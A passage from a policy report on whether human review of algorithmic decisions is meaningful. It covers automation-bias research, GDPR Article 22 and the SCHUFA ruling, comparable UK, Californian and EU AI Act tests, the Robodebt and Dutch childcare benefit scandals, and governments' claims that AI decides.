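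He argues that such policies also do harm by giving false assurance. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about it by pointing out that staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service praised the precision of a program that assessed job seekers, but called it only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the recommendation.

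Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and companies that had supplied the technology blamed its users. But the chief also said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives had not chosen to buy it, and even careful detectives would have had to reject nearly all its matches.

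Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how well the algorithm has done in open, rigorous tests.

People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unproven. An algorithm that has proved reliable can make most of the decisions that need little discretion. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if research shows that this helps. The agency must also test any human role it proposes, preferably first with ordinary participants and then with the staff who would do the work. It must keep monitoring that role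 after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Green's model for local government is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. He calls the whole arrangement institutional oversight.

Defenders of human review can reply that it still catches some errors, including ones that no advance test would find. Allegheny's fault appeared in the running system, where live database queries returned false zeros. The scores would have been wrong even if a council had approved a sound model and a well-tested role for staff. Staff who could hear the caller and open the records still protected some children.

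A reviewer also gives the people affected someone to talk to. A claimant can tell a clerk that the records confuse her with her sister, even if the program has no field for that. This matters even when reviewers are no more accurate than the system on average, because a claimant wants someone to consider her own case. But it helps only if the clerk can change the result based on what she says; otherwise the clerk has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

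Green does not propose to remove people from these decisions, so his plan is compatible with much of this defence. The disagreement is mainly about what an agency must prove beforehand. His case that human review gives false assurance when nobody has examined whether it works seems strong, particularly after the bail study. His broader claim that people cannot do this review is weaker, since it rests partly on laboratory tasks and he acknowledges the contrary evidence from Allegheny. A small agency may lack the money for two rounds of experiments, and could reasonably ask why it needs evidence for a new system when nobody tested the old way of deciding.

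### What helps reviewers

Reviewers without enough time have little choice but to accept the advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance on automated advice. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the model's typical mistakes, but to do that they needed to know its weaknesses.

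Giving reviewers information independent of the system is among the best-supported measures. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This keeps the suggestion from becoming the starting point for their own judgement. Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it forces them to think first, so an office that measures success by user satisfaction may remove this helpful requirement.

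Explanations from the system do not reliably help reviewers. Green reports studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions well, and others in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training has a better record, though it can reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

Reviewers also seem to need a real choice to feel responsible for the result. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Depending on their group, software let them choose from all six possible actions or only four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, people with one option made the best decisions, because the software always left a correct action available. But after a crash that no action could prevent, people with one option felt less responsible than the other groups.

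People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, though they performed no better. Institutions often want reviewers to improve results and take responsibility for them, but no arrangement in this experiment achieved both. The participants were not trained operators, and no real drone was at risk.

Evidence about protecting reviewers who reject a recommendation is less direct. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant committed a crime, a judge who had followed the advice could point to it, but one who had rejected it could not.

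Public pressure can push judges to follow the system in the same way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. In laboratory studies, by contrast, holding people accountable for their performance reduced automation bias. The results may differ because the experimenters judged people on accuracy, while voters mostly hear about the defendants whom a judge released.

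An office can unintentionally discourage staff from overriding an automated system if it requires a report only when they do, because agreeing saves them work and exposes them to less criticism. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may then approve a recommendation they doubt because they could not easily justify rejecting it. The office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, so that staff might also have to explain why they agreed with a bad recommendation.

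## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

Some legal protections apply only when a machine decides alone. A clerk who approves every recommendation without reading the file has arguably decided nothing. If a court agrees, an applicant who was refused a loan or benefit may be able to use those protections. Lawmakers therefore have to say how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human.

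### One word in Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

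Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that would let a company avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". European data-protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidelines that count human involvement only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

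The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in three of the four cases. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

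Uber had the burden of proof, which helped the drivers. A driver cannot see how long a reviewer looked at his file, so he would struggle to prove that the review was a formality.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A second way to avoid Article 22 is to have one company produce the score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

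SCHUFA is a private German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and requested that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

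The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The Court examined each condition in Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's process was plainly automated. On the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refused a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. It held that the agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

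This makes the clerk's role largely irrelevant to the legal question. The Court looked for human involvement in producing the score and found none, so it never had to assess how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's file. A bank that added a second or third signature to each refusal would not change the legal answer unless the people signing began departing from the score.

The Court argued mainly that treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision would let the agency circumvent Article 22, because the agency itself had refused nobody. The agency would then have no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally could not explain it, because it does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

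The judgment allows credit scores, but an agency whose customers rely on them this heavily needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, because the relevant provision regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### Did the Court put the decision in the wrong place?

If one bank refused everyone who scored below 85 and another refused everyone below 90, OQ would get a loan from the first but not the second, although SCHUFA had sent both the same score. The banks choose their own thresholds and can change them, and SCHUFA may not know what they are. Its position resembles that of a forecaster who gives two towns the same probability, so it is odd to say that SCHUFA made the decision.

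Verfassungsblog raises a related practical problem for the credit agency. The same score might be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another treats it as one factor among several. The agency must give people some information before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how every bank, employer or insurer will use the score.

The critics seem right that the bank keeps decision authority in this report's sense. But the Court was mainly asking who owes the applicant an explanation, and the agency is a sensible choice because only it can show her the calculation and correct a mistake in it. The bank's refusal can also still be a decision even if the score is one.

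Treating every credit score as a decision, however lenders use it, would remove the uncertainty. Verfassungsblog cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores for a reasonable fee and to name the key factors that lowered them. Treating every score as a decision would be easier to apply, because an agency would not have to guess how lenders use its scores. But it would also cover a score that a lender glanced at and ignored.

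The judgment leaves open the harder case of lenders that calculate their own scores, as many do. The Court stressed that OQ's case involved three parties. A bank that does its own scoring holds all the information an applicant could ask for, so the worry about a missing explanation is weaker. But a score that the bank's staff almost always follow affects the applicant just as much.

### What courts did next

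Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to the employment service's program for assessing job seekers, which the service had called a "second opinion". Counsellors made the final decision about which group a job seeker belonged to. The court held that the program's calculation could still be an automated decision if it largely determined the counsellors' choice, and sent the case back for a lower court to examine. The ruling extended the SCHUFA reasoning beyond credit and beyond cases with an outside scoring company, since the employment service used the program to sort its own clients.

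In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. SCHUFA's answer to OQ would probably not meet this standard.

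### Three other tests

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

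The Act also lets British companies automate most significant decisions without needing one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed test of whether a human reviewer counts as involved in a decision. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing and jobs,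 must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request, and usually either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, whether they make the decision or only advise the person who does. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

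The Act lets a provider argue that a system on the high-risk list should be exempt because it only does preparatory work or doesn't materially influence a decision's outcome. But this exception never covers systems that profile people, so a credit agency could not use SCHUFA's argument that it merely supplies information.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). Credit scoring falls under the earlier date. Lawmakers adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

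### The plan to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 itself, in another part of the same package, called the Digital Omnibus. The digital-rights campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

The proposal would also change the exception for contracts. At present, a company that says it needs automation for a contract may have to explain why a person couldn't make the decision equally well. Under the proposal, a person's ability to make the decision would no longer prevent the company from automating it.

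The Commission presents this as a way to make the law more certain. A lender that handles thousands of small applications would no longer have to claim that it could not hire a clerk to decide them, and applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for EDRi, replies that automation could become lawful simply because the business model depends on it. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, whose study Turki describes, applied the change to the Uber case and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a human could have done the work.

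The same study warns that a separate change would give employers more grounds to refuse requests for personal data. This could matter as much as the wording of Article 22, because workers often need the company's records to challenge its account of what a reviewer did.

Member states' drafts suggest that they have accepted only part of the Commission's plan for automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, restores the statement that people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its explanatory text keeps the looser test of necessity and adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

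Parliament has yet to agree its own position. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled many amendments, and *Ranking*, by the campaign group noyb, counts over 1,000 on data protection and online privacy. Talks between the institutions can begin only once Parliament agrees a position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In mid-November 2026 Parliament was still discussing the package, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

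### A lender with two minutes per file

A hypothetical lender buys its scores from an outside agency. In one month, the scores recommend refusing 1,000 applicants. The lender's clerk spends two minutes on each file and may depart from the score. She follows it in 970 cases and lends to the other 30 applicants.

In another version of the case, she has 20 minutes per file, training in how the score works, and the applicants' payslips and bank statements. She studies them and still refuses 970, perhaps because the score is good. The table shows how each test would probably apply, assuming that the lender is subject to all of them and that the AI Act's postponed rules are in force.

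| Test | Two minutes per file | Twenty minutes, with training and records |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | The agency's score is a decision | The score may still be a decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Solely automated, unless the lender can show that two minutes is meaningful | Meaningful human involvement |
| California's rules | Covered, because she cannot analyse the other information | Not covered |
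| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk; the clerk can disregard the score but may not understand it | High-risk; the lender is better placed to comply |

Under most of these laws, the clerk's signature is not enough in the first version, even though she has full formal authority over every loan. Her freedom to depart from the recommendation satisfies only one part of California's test. None of these laws sets a minimum time per file, and a lender could argue that two minutes is plenty for an applicant with no income, but this would be harder to argue for all 1,000 files.

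The second version shows where the tests differ. Under SCHUFA, the result depends on how strongly the outcome follows the score, and 97 per cent looks like "almost all cases" however hard the clerk worked. The British and Californian tests look at what she did. If she instead glanced at each file and reversed 400 refusals on a whim, the results might swap, because the lender would no longer be drawing strongly on the score but the clerk would not have analysed anything.

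A court cannot tell from the rate of agreement alone whether the clerk defers to the score. It would also need to know what she does when the score is wrong. Tests of her conduct come closer to showing this, but a lender can produce training certificates and timed logs for a clerk who never changes a bad result. The evidence from bail courts and child-protection offices suggests that even attentive review may fail to catch errors.

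The consequences also differ. In the EU the agency would need an exception, and the lender might need one for its own refusals. In Britain the lender could continue if it offered the safeguards. In California it would have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, if the rules applied to it. The state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy, so the rules may not apply to many ordinary consumer lenders. Article 14 does not by itself give a refused applicant the right to speak to anyone.

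Reviewing 1,000 files a month takes about 333 hours at 20 minutes each, or 33 hours at two minutes each. The lender could instead spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful files and two minutes on each of the rest, which would take about 63 hours. This might catch most of the errors that a reviewer can catch. But each applicant has a separate claim to a meaningful decision, and 900 of them would still get only two minutes of review. The lender could lawfully treat those 900 as automated decisions if it met the conditions for them, which would be more honest than calling them human decisions.

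### Choices that affect a whole town

All the rules on automated decisions described here cover people whose data a company or public body has processed. A flood program like IDR4M, which Katori tested, rates squares of land. If a mayor approved all its suggestions without thinking, residents would have to leave their homes on a program's advice, but Article 22 would probably give them no right to an explanation or a human review. Similarly, a central bank that followed a model each month to set interest rates would change the cost of mortgages across a country without having to process anyone's personal data.

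The AI Act covers slightly more. Its high-risk list includes systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances, and safety components in road traffic and in water and power supply. It does not list flood forecasts used to order evacuations, or models that guide monetary policy. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so missile warning is left to separate commitments by nuclear states.

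Other law still applies to these choices. A resident may be able to challenge an evacuation order in court, and company directors have a duty to stay informed about some dangers. But these rules seldom specify how much a mayor or a central banker must understand about a model before relying on it.

Extending Article 22 to cover evacuation orders would not work well, because a mayor cannot reopen an order for one household without deciding something about the whole street. Individual review is easier for loan refusals, which a lender can reverse one at a time without affecting other applicants. Residents would gain more from a chance to question the evacuation threshold before the rainy season, for example through a council vote of the kind Green proposes for government algorithms.

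A right to contest decisions is also of little use when a system fails to warn people. If the flood map doesn't mark a district as at risk and the district floods, the families there have no decision to contest.

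## When an institution says that the machine decided

Even people who can contest a decision may be told that no person made it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother's death, relying on an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused his claim because another page of its website ruled out retroactive requests. When he brought the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the idea and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars.

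Governments seldom say that a machine decided, but the public often hears that an algorithm ruined families or that an AI will soon award contracts. One way to check such a claim is to ask who chose the goal, the rule and the data, and who had to prove what.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The nickname suggests a robot was in charge. A royal commission investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method.

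The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, asked the tax office how much each person's employers had reported paying them in a year. A program compared that amount with the income the person had declared while on benefit. If the two did not match, the department told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or confirmed the annual figure, the program divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the program recorded a debt.

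By law, benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In an invented example with simpler rules than the real ones, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student earns $1,300 in each of ten fortnights over the summer and claims nothing then. In the other 16 fortnights she earns nothing, so she is entitled to the full $500 she receives each time and owes nothing.

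Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, which is $350 above the limit. The program would therefore cut her benefit by $175 in each of the 16 fortnights and record a debt of $2,800. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty. If her employer had entered the ten fortnights she worked instead of the whole year, the program would have recorded no debt.

| Earnings and claims | True debt | Debt from averaging over the year |
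|---|---|---|
| $1,300 in ten fortnights; claims only in the other 16 | $0 | $2,800 |
| $1,300 in ten fortnights; claims $500 in those ten and hides the wages | $5,000 | $1,750 |
| $500 in every fortnight; claims $500 in all 26 and hides the wages | $4,550 | $4,550 |

In these examples, averaging is accurate only for the person with steady pay, and it understates what the second person owes. The social-policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out on the site Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He had warned about the method in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

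For years, the department had compared tax records with the income people declared. Staff used the mismatches to pick about 20,000 files a year. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The projected savings from Robodebt depended on removing most of that work. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

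People now had to disprove a debt with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

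### What the officials knew

Lawyers questioned the method before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* dates the first advice to November 2014.

| Date | Advice or ruling | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Sent Cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary |
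| Early 2017 | One in-house lawyer accepted averaging "as a last resort", without citing any law | Gave this advice to the Ombudsman, and the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it |
| Over several years | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts based only on averaging | Corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft said that averaging was not permissible | Never asked for a final version |
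| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | Recalculated that person's debt as zero and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | Settled a second case and stopped the practice in November |

Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on the plan in February 2015. The document he signed included advice that the plan would need new legislation. Less than two weeks later, the draft for Cabinet said that it would not. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had really changed. Morrison has rejected its findings against him.

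By early 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly false debts. Ministers attacked the critics and maintained that the system had not changed. In April the Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about government, reported that the debts the scheme raised were accurate based on the information available. Department staff had contributed a good deal to his report, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

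The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a total of $1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the royal commission, estimates that about 433,000 people had such debts.

Any clerk can divide by 26, but software contributed to the harm by making it easy to do so for hundreds of thousands of people. Ministers and officials still made all the choices about whom to pursue and on what evidence.

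The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. Publication would have helped people who could not work out why they owed money. But it probably would not have ended the scheme alone, since a national welfare organisation explained the flaw to the minister in December 2016 and the department continued the scheme for almost three more years.

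### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a more complicated program, which learned from data. The authority's benefits office pays parents a childcare allowance and reclaims it if they were not entitled to it. Over more than a decade, the office demanded large sums from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had at most made a mistake in their paperwork. Many accounts of the scandal put the algorithm at its centre. A parliamentary committee investigated and called its report *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented Injustice".

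Much of the damage came from a rule that made parents repay the whole allowance if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parent has to pay €2,000, but she can prove that she paid only €1,500. The tax authority would reclaim all €10,000. A proportionate rule would cover the same fraction of the €11,500 she can document and reclaim about €420.

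Officials said the law left them no choice, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law allowed a proportionate repayment. The committee therefore criticised judges and parliament as well as the tax authority.

Officials made the effects of the rule worse. When a fraud team suspected a childminding agency, it treated the parents who used that agency as suspects too. In one case it stopped the allowances of about 300 families before examining their individual cases. Officials also denied ordinary repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted wrongly towards the roughly 300 families and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

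The risk model only scored applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Staff had also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud, so the discrimination was not confined to the model.

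The 300 families would probably have lost their allowances even without the model, because the investigation began with suspicions about their agency. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, foreign parents would still have faced unfair checks because of the model, but a missing receipt would not have ruined them.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ministers wanted budget savings | Ministers and parliament wanted a crackdown on fraud |
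| Rule | Officials proposed averaging and Cabinet approved the scheme | The tax authority demanded full repayment, and judges upheld this until 2019 |
| Data | Officials relied on annual figures from employers | Officials gave the model applicants' nationality |
| Burden of proof | Recipients had to disprove the averaged figure | Parents had to document every payment |
| What the software did | Applied a fixed rule on a large scale | Learned which applications to send for checking |

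Only the last row shows a real difference in the extent to which people chose the result. Australian officials knew exactly how their program would treat any given income, whereas nobody at the Dutch tax authority set each indicator's weight in the model.

### Does a learning system leave nobody to blame?

We normally blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. A programmer who writes fixed rules usually meets that condition, but a learning system forms its own rules from data and may keep changing them in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict in detail how it will behave. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unjust. He used the term "responsibility gap" for the result that nobody is responsible, since the machine cannot take the blame either.

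His critics reply that he asks for more foresight than we usually do. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground does not know which child it will bite. Similarly, an office that uses a model with a 5 per cent error rate on 100,000 cases can expect 5,000 mistakes, even if it cannot predict which cases it will get wrong. The office chooses whether to accept that number, how to check the results and how difficult to make appeals. A firm that buys its model from a vendor gives up some control, but it still chooses to buy the model and keep using it.

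The reply gets stronger with time, because once complaints reveal a pattern, keeping the system is a new decision that people make with better information. The Dutch tax authority supplied the data on nationality and could have looked at which families the model was selecting, even though it did not choose the model's weights.

Investigators can often identify the people responsible. Australia's public service commissioner reported in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in their work on Robodebt.

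Matthias still seems right about some cases. An office might test a model carefully, monitor it and offer easy appeals, and the model might still fail in a way no expert expected. It would be unfair to call anyone there culpable. But the office could still owe the victims compensation, just as an employer may have to pay for an employee's accident without being at fault. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that culpability is only one kind of responsibility. Even when no one is culpable, officials may have to explain a decision to the person affected, answer for it to the public, and prevent the next failure.

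Even without software, a large organisation can divide a decision among so many people that no single person seems to have done much. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led a new government a year later. People disagree about whether the resignation amounted to taking responsibility.

### Blame for the person nearest the machine

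Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that no one will be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes systems in which the human operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

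One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut the supply of emergency water. Early accounts blamed human error, although the designers had given the operators a misleading display.

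Official review duties can put people in the same position. A clerk with two minutes per file has to sign the refusals, and her name will be on any that turn out to be wrong. The detectives in Green's Detroit example were in much the same situation.

Under Elish's idea, an operator can still be at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and had done little to check whether its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she also took blame that belonged partly to the company.

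In Robodebt, blame fell on the people the department pursued rather than on its staff. The department applied a 10 per cent penalty on the assumption that these people had failed to report income, so it treated a faulty average as evidence of their misconduct.

### The Emirates' two-year target

Other governments have announced in advance that machines will decide. On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates said that half of its government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning software that plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister promises "autonomous execution and decision-making" but also describes AI as a partner that will "support decisions", which is a different role. An agent that renews a licence once the fee arrives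 makes few choices, while one that refuses a residence permit would make a decision that somebody may want to contest.

The announcement cites no law that lets an agent make decisions on its own, and it makes people responsible for the programme. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees it, and the minister of cabinet affairs chairs a task force. The government plans to introduce agents in phases and assess the results as it goes. But it named no service in which an agent already decides, and it did not explain how it will determine what counts as half of a government. The announcement is therefore evidence only of what the government intends to do by April 2028.

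It may already be affecting officials, however. The government will assess ministers and directors partly on how fast they adopt the technology. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reports that quality of implementation will count too, but speed is easier to measure. A minister who delays an agent because it makes poor decisions could look merely slow. If agents in the Emirates end up with little supervision, it will be partly because of how the government chose to judge its ministers.

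### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, introduced Diella, a chatbot with a woman's face and traditional dress, as a member of his cabinet. He said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation, according to reporter.gr's *Ράμα* (2025).

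Diella had started that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The state's information-technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

Rama holds the legal power. The presidential decree on his new government made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament can be a minister, so software cannot be one.

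Diella's known activities include helping people obtain documents and delivering a recorded or generated speech to parliament. Neither shows that it has ever chosen a supplier. Rama described a much vaguer purpose than awarding every tender when he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

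Rama argues for using a machine because it has no friends or cousins to favour. He is partly right, since a program that scores bids by fixed criteria cannot accept a bribe, but people write the criteria. An official who wants a particular company to win can require a certificate that only this company holds, and even fair scoring will then produce the corrupt result.

By September 2026, Albanian investigators were examining alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella, Albania's AI minister, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations concern people at the agency, and the investigation doesn't establish that Diella was built to hide corruption. If the allegations prove true, though, the agency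 will be poorly placed to vouch for a system that was supposed to end corruption.

The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice were used for Diella, says she agreed to their use only on e-Albania. She is suing the government and Rama for a million euros. In early 2026, a court in Tirana refused to order Diella's immediate suspension but allowed the case to continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

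### An AI on the board in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its main state companies, gave its AI system, SKAI, a vote on its board and in October 2025 presented it as a "digital independent member". SKAI analyses regulations, other documents and the board's decisions since 2008, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Unveils Region’s First AI-Powered Board Member with Voting Rights* quotes the fund's claim that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together".

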